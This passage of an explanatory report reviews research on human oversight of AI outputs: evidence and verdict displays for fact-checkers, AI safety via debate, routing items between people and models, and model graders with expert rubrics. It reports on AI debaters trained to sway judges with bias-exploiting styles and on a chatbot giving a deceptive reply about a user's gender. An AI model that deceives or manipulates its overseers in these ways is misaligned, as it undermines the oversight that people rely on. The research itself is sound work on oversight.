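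The version with evidence, reasoning and verdicts shows why more information didn't lead to better ratings. Raters who saw it were right 69.8% of the time overall, which implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong. Their accuracy rose by about 15 points on the 60.5% of sentences where the AI was right and fell by about 16 on the rest, so the losses cancelled most of the gains. If those effects stayed the same, showing this version would do more harm than good once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. The benefit would be much larger on sentences that the AI nearly always gets right, but a developer who routes by confidence doesn't send those to people.

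The AI may find the right page but misread it, so its evidence can help even when its verdict is wrong. For example, it might quote the hospital's rule for babies under three months and then decide that a fever of 38.5°C is too mild to matter. A rater who sees only the quotation can apply the rule correctly, but one who also sees the verdict may stop reading.

Showing the AI's confidence alongside its verdict didn't stop raters from following the AI too much. The assistant labelled a confidence score of 65% as "low", so all 280 sentences would have carried that label in the versions that displayed it. A low-confidence label warns raters that a verdict is unreliable but doesn't tell them what is wrong with it.

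Offering raters money for accuracy didn't stop them from over-relying on the report with reasoning and verdicts either. In a separate test, the team offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw evidence scored 72.4% and those without assistance scored 68.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

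The case for showing only evidence is weaker than it first looks, because with nine comparisons there is almost a one in five chance that at least one would look as good as the evidence result by luck. Showing only evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other kinds of assistance.

Other experiments point in the same direction. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. In Si and colleagues' study, the Wikipedia passages helped people without making them worse on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

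In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. They could open two evidence documents on the same screen, and they rated these as the most useful source of information in every condition. Keeping the documents on the screen probably helped, since people in a study the paper cites followed links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Participants used the evidence less when they also had an explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

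That experiment also provides some evidence in favour of explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that they didn't increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. However, the people without an explanation still saw the AI's verdict and its certainty. The result suggests that adding an explanation does little extra harm when people already see the verdict, but it doesn't measure how much harm the verdict itself does.

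### How much of the improvement came from practice

Jain and colleagues reran the version that showed raters evidence, this time with 264 raters, because a fair test of it with majority voting needed more ratings per sentence. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority was right 84.5% of the time. When the team combined these majority verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences, total accuracy reached 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with unassisted raters.

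But the unassisted ratings came from the first wave of the study, and the evidence group worked later. It was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its members had probably practised the task, and some may have seen the same sentences. A third wave shows how much this could matter. By then, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. (The majority figures are less useful for measuring this change, because the paper gives the first wave's majority accuracy as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.)

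| Verdicts used for the 280 uncertain sentences | Total accuracy |
|---|---|
| First wave, unassisted | 89.3% |
| Later group, with evidence | 91.3% |
| Third wave, unassisted | 90.3% |
| Third wave, with evidence | 90.5% |
| Third wave, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Practised raters without assistance achieved half of the two-point improvement, even with only 3.6 ratings per sentence, compared with 5.5 in the first wave. Fewer ratings make a majority vote less accurate, so with as many as in the first wave, they might have come even closer to 91.3%.

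The second wave gives the clearest estimate of evidence's effect, because its ten groups worked at the same time. Evidence raised individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences by 6 points, or about 0.9 points over the whole set. So evidence may account for roughly one of the two points when raters are new to the task, and for almost nothing once they are practised. The estimate is rough because it applies an individual improvement to a majority vote, but it seems a better guide than the 91.3%.

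By the third wave, the fullest report, which gave evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% without assistance to 70.0%. This makes sense if practised raters already get most of the answers that the AI gets right. Correct verdicts would then improve fewer of their answers, and wrong verdicts could mislead them on more questions they would have got right.

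The study doesn't show why the raters improved. They may have learned from the task or from similar projects run by other teams, or the weaker ones may have dropped out. Whatever the reason, an assistant tested on new raters may not help the people still working on the project six months later.

### Two AI systems arguing opposite sides

If one AI's report can mislead a rater, a second AI might point out its flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for different answers while a person decides who wins. The idea relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth, even about things the judge could not have worked out alone.

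In their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination in the world, because each debater has a reason to bring up the strongest objection to the other's choice.

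In a mathematical example, Alice says how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, and Bob thinks she is lying. She must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge only needs to check that number and a little addition.

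Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single answer without a debate can only settle problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. The researchers call this an analogy, since real debaters make mistakes and real judges can't always tell which of two statements is true. A dispute about a fever also may not depend on one fact the judge can check.

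Early experiments with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text, and the arguments didn't help. The team added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges, who could look at the text for up to five minutes, were right 74.8% of the time with short extracts alone and 72.2% after also reading the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not significant.

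Debate did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where experienced human debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read at all. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, there was no difference between the two methods.

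Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that AI debaters helped human judges in a similar set-up. The judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% with a single adviser, and 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. Software marked which quotations came from the story. In tests with AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, while making a single adviser more persuasive reduced it.

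The hidden story probably explains much of the difference, because debaters who can quote a text the judge can't see give the judge information as well as arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern using AI models as judges. Debate beat direct answering on questions about a hidden text, but results were mixed when the debaters had no extra information.

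This also helps explain why the opposing reports in the DeepMind study were no use. Raters who saw them were right 64.9% of the time, slightly but not significantly below the unassisted group. Those raters could search the web themselves, so the reports contained little they couldn't have found. The reports were also very long, and the debaters never replied to each other. Raters didn't over-rely on the reports, since they did no worse when the AI's usual verdict was wrong, but they also did no better when it was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored the reports.

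### When opposing arguments help

Opposing arguments may be more useful when people start with a mistaken belief. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single adviser. The gain from debate was about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical participants.

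The single adviser in that comparison argued for the wrong answer half the time, which was a serious handicap. A real assistant may be right much more often. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If people responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, they would judge better with the adviser than with debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate therefore makes most sense when the developer has reason to distrust the assistant or cannot tell how often it is right.

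Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The improvement after debate is large, but accuracy started below chance and ended not far above it. Each group had roughly a hundred people or fewer, so the 9-point gap between the final scores could easily be luck.

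Their results also suggest some simple improvements. Accuracy reached 65.3% when groups of judges read the debates and then voted, with votes weighted by confidence. Having the judges discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further. About 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, so a developer could ask for more opinions on judgements below that level.

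A simpler option is to have a single AI write arguments for and against its own answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on exam problems that participants mostly couldn't solve, with AI answers that were right half the time. Seeing only arguments in favour raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong answers from 53% to about 58%. With arguments on both sides, people accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones.

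People who saw two-sided arguments and people who saw the AI's full reasoning had the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, so Palod and colleagues go too far in concluding that only the two-sided arguments truly helped people tell right from wrong. The people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Two-sided arguments are the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, as it would be with the baby's fever. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

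Si and colleagues also tried showing people arguments both for and against a claim. This reduced over-reliance compared with a single explanation, but people were no more accurate than when they read the Wikipedia passages. In one example, ChatGPT had to argue against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons and that only one spacecraft has visited it. It wrote that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the claim and that proposals for future missions meant more than one spacecraft had already been there. Arguments this bad are easy for a judge to reject, but a stronger model might argue much more convincingly for a falsehood.

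### Style and the judges' biases

The judge may also respond to how an argument sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and choose the culprit. In most debates, one side argued in a style intended to exploit a common bias, while the facts of the story stayed the same. On average, this shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether its answer was right or wrong.

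The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary debates, because the researchers told the AI to use these styles and kept only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one AI judge. If both debaters used the same styles, the advantage might partly cancel out. But training debaters to win would encourage them to discover such styles, and a judge may learn less from either debater if both use them skilfully. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using the style, though those who did were less likely to choose that side.

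Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not be the cause, because there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, and the ones where the right side went first may just have been easier. Switching the order for half the judges would show whether order affects accuracy.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections. They didn't test one, but participants who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave only other reasons. Careful people may be more likely to mention evidence, so a checklist might not give everyone else the same advantage.

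### Choosing a design

A developer should first measure how accurate the AI and unassisted raters are at each level of the AI's confidence, using items with a reliable answer key. If people are more accurate where the AI is unsure, routing those items to them is worthwhile even without an assistant. The developer should choose the confidence threshold for routing on one set of items and test it on another. Well-trained fact-checkers should also review a random sample of the items that the AI judged confidently. In the DeepMind study, about 8% of those judgements would have been wrong, and ordinary raters checking them would have introduced many errors of their own.

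For questions of fact, a sensible default is to show raters quoted evidence, with the source on the same screen, and leave out the AI's verdict. The benefit may be small, but evidence has a better record than verdicts with reasoning, particularly on items where the AI is unsure. Evidence also slows raters down. Every kind of assistance in the DeepMind study increased the time per sentence, and a plain list of search results increased it most, so it is worth having the AI pick out the useful quotations. If a developer wants raters to see a verdict, it can ask for their own judgement first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance.

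Debate is worth trying when raters can't read the material themselves, perhaps because it is too long or technical, or when the developer suspects that a single assistant is misleading the raters. The debaters should reply to each other in short turns, and software should verify their quotations. Half of the raters should see the debate in the opposite order. If raters can easily look up the answer, quotations will probably help them more than a debate.

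Whatever the assistant shows, some randomly chosen raters should work without it throughout the project. Comparing the groups only on the items the AI got wrong will show over-reliance even while the overall average is still rising. It will also show when the unassisted raters have become good enough that the assistant is holding the others back.

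## Testing whether people and AI together judge better than either alone

Giving raters an AI assistant often makes them more accurate, but the combination may still be no better than the AI alone. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, whose average diagnostic accuracy was 75% with traditional resources. With an AI system, it was 82% when the clinician gave an opinion first and 85% when the AI did. The AI alone scored 90%. Its lead over the assisted clinicians wasn't statistically significant, but the trial provides no evidence that they were more accurate than the AI.

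People and AI are complementary if, together, they judge more accurately than the better of the two does alone. To test for this, a developer has to score the people, the AI and the combination on the same items. Few experiments test all three. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of those results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

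### Opportunity, risk and the ceiling

These three scores show whether a combination works. To understand why, the developer needs to know how often people and the AI make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put the same 3,957 questions to people and to AI models. A committee of three raters answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The committees were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3%.

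| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The 12.7% is the opportunity, the share of items where using the people's answer would correct an error by the AI. The 15.5% is the risk, the share where it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who always knew which source to pick would fail only on the 22.0% that both got wrong. With $\Omega$ for the opportunity, the ceiling is therefore

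$$P(\text{AI right}) + \Omega = 65.3\% + 12.7\% = 78.0\%$$

The ceiling exceeds the better source's score by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which is 12.7 points here.

A real router will sometimes pick the wrong source. Suppose it picks the people's answer on 60% of the opportunity items and 20% of the risk items. It then gains 0.6 × 12.7 − 0.2 × 15.5, or about 4.5 points, over Sonnet alone. A router that chooses the people's answer at random half the time loses 1.4 points.

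The ceiling depends on how much the two sources' errors overlap, as well as on their scores. If the errors had been independent, people would have been right on 62.5% of the items Sonnet got wrong, the opportunity would have been 21.7%, and the ceiling would have been 87.0%. The real figures are lower because people and the AI tend to fail on the same questions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the conditions that errors have to meet for people and AI together to do better than either alone, and reports that current models don't naturally meet them on forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had little effect.

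A high ceiling doesn't always mean that human judgement is useful, though. Suppose every question had a yes-or-no answer and the developer replaced the raters with coin flips. The coin would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, giving an opportunity of about 17% and a ceiling of about 83%, which is higher than with real people. But nobody could get near that ceiling, because nothing indicates when the coin is right.

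Some of the 12.7% is surely luck of this kind. Shi and colleagues also found that pairing either model with people gave a higher ceiling (78% to 79% on the test items) than pairing the two models with each other (75%). They take this to mean that people offer more complementary information than a second model does. They may be right, but raters who guessed a lot would also raise the ceiling. Asking a second committee the same questions would help separate the two explanations, because lucky guesses are less likely to repeat.

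### How assistance can lower the ceiling

The study tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet gave the rater up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into subtasks, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest to the rater, who could also change the pre-filled ones. Gemini then either split up whatever was still unresolved or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

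| | People alone, compared with Sonnet | With Sonnet's candidate answers | People alone, compared with Gemini | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Share of the model's errors that people got right | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Ceiling | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

The opportunity is the share of items that the model gets wrong multiplied by the share of those that people get right. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items. The share of those that people got right fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so the opportunity fell from 12.7% to 7.1%, and the ceiling fell by the same 5.6 points.

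Higher human accuracy isn't enough. On Gemini's subtasks, people became 2 points more accurate, but the ceiling fell by about 5. Their accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the items Gemini got right, where a developer could have used Gemini's answer anyway. Some of the lost corrections may have been lucky guesses, which would make the real loss smaller than the fall in the ceiling.

In one example, a user had asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". The chatbot picked "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is male. When the user then asked about their gender, it replied that it had no information about it. The raters had to judge whether that reply was deceptive. All three unassisted raters gave the right answer, which was yes. Sonnet's candidates included a confident argument that the reply was truthful and a weaker one that it was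 deceptive, and two of the three assisted raters chose "truthful". (The researchers picked this example from the items on which assistance changed people's answers most.)

Shi and colleagues hid Sonnet's confidence and its ranking of the candidates to discourage raters from deferring to it, but this doesn't seem to have been enough. In the dataset on deception, when the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The reasons may have shown which answer Sonnet ranked first.

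### Large gains, large losses and the study's limits

The eight datasets range from questions about cultural knowledge to plans that a household robot should either carry out or refuse. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters recruited online, with at least three ratings per question in each condition.

Both kinds of assistance raised people's accuracy by more than 30 points on a small dataset about bias and fairness, drawn from legislation and medical sources. But the developer could have got more accurate answers from Sonnet alone, which scored 84.5% on the 58 test questions. People scored 69.0% with Sonnet's candidates and 72.4% with Gemini's subtasks, and Gemini alone also scored 72.4%.

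On factual questions that required searching the web, Sonnet's candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points. The drop seems to come from a fault in the assistant, which wrote its answers from memory. Sonnet could search the web when the researchers tested it alone, but not when it assisted raters. The result is a reason to be wary of assistants that can't look things up, but it doesn't show that candidate answers are harmful in general.

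The results on robot plans may be more worrying. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. Average accuracy gives a missed danger the same weight as a needless refusal, though most developers would consider the missed danger worse.

None of these comparisons establishes that assistance caused the change. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning raters at random. Only 11 people rated the robot plans without assistance, and only 13 rated the questions on bias and fairness, so a few unusually careful or careless raters could have made a big difference. Each kind of assistance also used a different model, so the study can't show whether candidates or subtasks work better.

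The raters weren't specialists, and doctors or security engineers might have corrected more errors and trusted the assistant less. For a fifth of the items, the answer key was a user's preference between two replies, not a fact, and the raters didn't see the earlier conversation that the user had seen. A rater who disagreed with the user hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

Shi and colleagues also chose tasks where people had room to help. They excluded datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, and many candidate datasets failed this test because models were already close to perfect on them. The opportunity on an ordinary rating job could therefore be much smaller than 12.7%.

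### Why routing gained so little

The researchers tried to reach the ceiling by routing each item to either people or the AI. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, method of rescaling confidence, and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they kept the routing rule that did best on the test items, which should bias the results upward. On average, routing still scored 0.3 points below whichever of the two, people or the AI, did better alone.

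That comparison is demanding because it uses whichever source turned out to be better on each dataset, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Across all test items, the best rule for routing items between Sonnet and unassisted people scored 68.0%, about a point above Sonnet alone. The highest possible score was 79.1%, so routing achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

The main difficulty was that confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Across pairs of one item Sonnet got right and one it got wrong, its stated confidence was higher on the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the three raters. Developers can rescale confidence so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, but this barely changes which items have the lowest confidence, so the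 router still sends people much the same items.

Routing questions to either people or the AI worked worst on the three datasets where oversight matters most, which cover deception, sabotage and unsafe plans. One routing method compared how consistently people and the AI answered, and another had a language model read the question and choose between them. On those three datasets, about 59% of the useful human corrections were caught by neither method, compared with only 3% or 4% on the other five. On 39 unsafe robot plans that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so comparing consistency gave no reason to prefer the people's answers.

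A model's internal activity might reveal errors that its stated confidence doesn't. The team tried several ways of using this activity in Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, but none consistently beat whichever was more accurate alone, the people or the AI.

### The earlier study with GPT-5 mini

The study builds on *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5 mini and 1,886 questions from nine sources. Rishub Jain, the first author of the DeepMind fact-checking study, led both projects, so the three studies aren't fully independent. On the 952 test questions used for routing, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9%. The best routing method reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The researchers estimated that their test had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an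 effect that small.

People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items. Since people were 19 points less accurate overall, the AI must have been right and people wrong on about 28%, or three times as many. A router therefore has to be very selective about which items it sends to people if it is to improve on the AI alone.

Xu and colleagues also showed raters the AI's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone, a difference of less than one question in the 122 tested. Accuracy improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, which is where the developer needed the help. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the DeepMind study's definition, because assisted raters did no worse than unassisted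 raters when the AI was wrong.

Dividing questions into subtasks seemed to help with reading and factual questions but did not help with detecting deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI would create subtasks about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues tried to fix this by having the model state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it.

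The earlier study also found that humans seemed better at some things, such as noticing social manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for a router, but on average the router did no better than the AI alone. Patterns found in one set of tasks may not help much in another.

### Where combining people and AI has worked

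Broader research has found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). For generative AI, the corresponding figures in the 2026 update are 0.53 and −0.35. AI agents extracted the data for the update and the human checks were small, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

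Comparing combinations with the better of people alone and AI alone is slightly unfair to the combinations. Chance affects both scores, so picking the higher one after the experiment favours whichever source was lucky. This bias is unlikely to explain the largest differences in the 2024 analysis, however. Combinations beat both sources when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46) and did much worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

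In one experiment, people and AI together judged better than either alone on one task but not on another. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, which is a plausible guess about why the two tasks differed.

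In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. With a router, raters don't need to know when to trust the AI, so routing can work even when the AI is better overall. It worked in the DeepMind study because the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy and people did better than the AI where the AI was unsure. Neither condition held reliably in the two later studies.

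Combining human and AI judgements also worked in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, which used over 2,000 written medical cases. Groups that mixed physicians and language models did better than individual physicians or models, and better than groups of only physicians or only models. The humans were trained physicians, and the task may also have suited combining, because when there are hundreds of possible diagnoses, two separate sources that name the same one are quite likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, because two sources that are both wrong always give the same answer.

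People may also need a chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. AI explanations were associated with worse results when participants got no such feedback (g = −0.31) and seemingly better results when they did (g = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). No experiment varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies may explain this.

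### A test plan

The developer should randomly assign raters to work with or without assistance, and run the groups at the same time. The AI alone should have the same tools as the assistant, including web search. Every group should have the same number of ratings per item. At one point, Shi and colleagues had about seven unassisted ratings per factual question and about three assisted ones, and the extra ratings made working without assistance look better than it was. Their software also discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers to the cultural questions because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the answers given with subtasks. This difference had created most of the apparent benefit of the subtasks.

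The test set should contain plenty of items that the AI gets confidently wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 1,000 ordinary items contain only 50 errors, which is too few to reliably detect even a fall from 36.7% to 20.6% in the share of errors that people correct. The developer can find more by running the AI several times on questions with known answers and keeping those where it repeats the same mistake. When calculating overall accuracy, the developer should weight these extra items by how common they are in real work.

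Some raters should give their own answer before they see the AI's. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. If raters never abandon an answer that they and the AI agree on, the combination beats the AI alone only when raters overrule it correctly more often than incorrectly, and beats the raters alone only when they switch to the AI's answer correctly more often than incorrectly. These counts show whether raters need to get better at overruling the AI or at deciding when to switch to its answer. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that when the AI was much more accurate than people, they could be discouraged from correcting it. Asking for a first answer may make raters more careful, so another group should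 use the assistant as it would work in production.

Time per item matters because a developer could hire more raters instead of giving them AI assistance. If an assisted rating takes twice as long, assisted ratings should be compared with twice as many unassisted ones. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in time didn't consistently improve accuracy. The developer should also report missed dangers and needless refusals separately.

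Testing a routing rule requires many items. Suppose the rule corrects 3% of the AI's answers and makes another 2% wrong, for a net gain of one percentage point. An 80% chance of detecting that gain requires about 3,900 items, roughly four times as many as Xu and colleagues had for testing.

The developer should repeat the test as raters gain experience, since the DeepMind raters eventually did as well without the evidence that had helped them at first. The developer should also repeat it with fresh questions for each new model. People can add accuracy only by correcting the AI's errors, so once a model is right 98% of the time, they can add at most two percentage points.

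## Making scarce human judgement cover more outputs

The contractors who wrote critiques for McAleese and colleagues took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. At that pace, 10,000 critiques would take about 8,300 hours, or more if a few took much longer than the median. That work would cost about $717,000 at $86 an hour, the average Mercor says it pays its experts, according to Fortune (2026). It would cost about $258,000 at $31 an hour, the average for all AI trainers in Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, and $3.3 million at the $400 an hour that recruiters have offered lawyers. These sums exclude recruitment, the data company's margin and a second expert to check the work.

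A model can write a critique for less than a cent. For *CriticEval* (2024), GPT-4 critiqued about 400 answers for $3.09. The human annotation cost $303.53, about a hundred times as much, even though the annotators spent only eight minutes per answer and earned $5.69 an hour. A developer with a fixed budget therefore wants people to do reusable work, or to judge only the items where their judgement matters most.

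### AI raters following written principles

In Constitutional AI, a model judges outputs against written principles, so a page of principles can guide any number of judgements. A 2026 review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at a much lower cost.

AI labels did slightly better than human labels in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). A model with 125 million parameters labelled comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, and a model ten times larger trained on those labels. The larger model scored 65.9, compared with 64.4 when it trained on the original human labels. Training on only the 30% of labels that the smaller model was most confident about raised the score to 67.7.

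The tiny model learned to label from human comparisons, and a model that learns from many raters can average out their individual mistakes, so these results don't mean that it understood people's preferences better than people do. Some of the gain at 30% may also come from discarding ambiguous pairs, which a developer could do with human labels too. Both models are very small by current standards.

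A bigger worry is that AI raters may also be used to evaluate the trained model. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), AI judges and people compared a model before and after training on written reward criteria. The majority of AI judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. For people, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%, mostly because they declared more ties. Leaving out ties, the trained model won 83% of the time with AI judges and 85% with people. That is reassuring, although the test was small and the people weren't experts.

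AI raters agree less well with people about fiction. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs in which people had preferred a human-written story to one by a language model. The reward models did much worse on these than on pairs of AI-written stories, because they tended to favour AI writing. A developer who uses such a reward model to train a story-writing model will push that model further towards the style that readers like less. If the developer then uses the model's stories as training examples for the next one, the preference for AI writing could become harder to remove.

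An AI rater's own preferences affect every comparison it makes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that AI feedback can work even when the rater and the model being trained started as the same model, but the two may then share mistakes that the written principles would not correct.

### Model graders applying experts' rubrics

A rubric gives the AI rater much more to go on than a general principle, but experts have to write it. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, describe a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. A case took doctors 8 to 16 hours to write, plus two to four hours for an independent review. That adds up to between 35,000 and 40,000 hours, more than four times as long as the 10,000 critiques. (The paper puts the cost at roughly RMB 1.6 million, which works out to about $6 an hour. Either the doctors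 earned very little or one of the estimates is off.)

Grading 11 chatbots on every case then takes 825,000 verdicts, which no developer would want to buy from doctors.

To see whether a model could give those verdicts, the team had two groups of doctors grade the same answers to 250 of the cases, which produced 82,500 matched decisions. The first group had 90 doctors, mostly residents, and the second had 45, mostly more senior. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the chatbot.

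| Model grader | Agreement with first group | Agreement with second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on doctors' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 |

GPT-5.1 therefore agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, much like HealthBench's grader. But its mistakes were mostly on the strict side. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of doctors marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Doctors often disagreed about answers that were broadly sensible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital. GPT-5.1 may be less likely to give credit for what an answer implies.

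A strict grader does little harm to a ranking of chatbots if it is equally strict with all of them. GPT-5.1 and the trained grader agreed on four of the top five chatbots. But training a chatbot with a strict grader could push it to spell out everything, as in the several-page answer about a baby's fever.

The trained grader looks better than a second group of doctors, but the test was fairly easy. The grader had learned from about 52,000 verdicts on answers by 12 other chatbots, apparently to the same 250 cases, so it had probably already seen the criteria and how these doctors applied them. A developer who wants to grade answers to new questions needs results on new cases, which would be a harder test.

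Even a perfect grader would copy any fault in the rubric into every score. When doctors wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, other doctors found that the answers met only 34% of the criteria. The rubrics evidently require much more than a doctor would normally write. Patients may need the additional content, but if they don't, a model grader will apply the wrong standard 825,000 times.

### Checking a random sample

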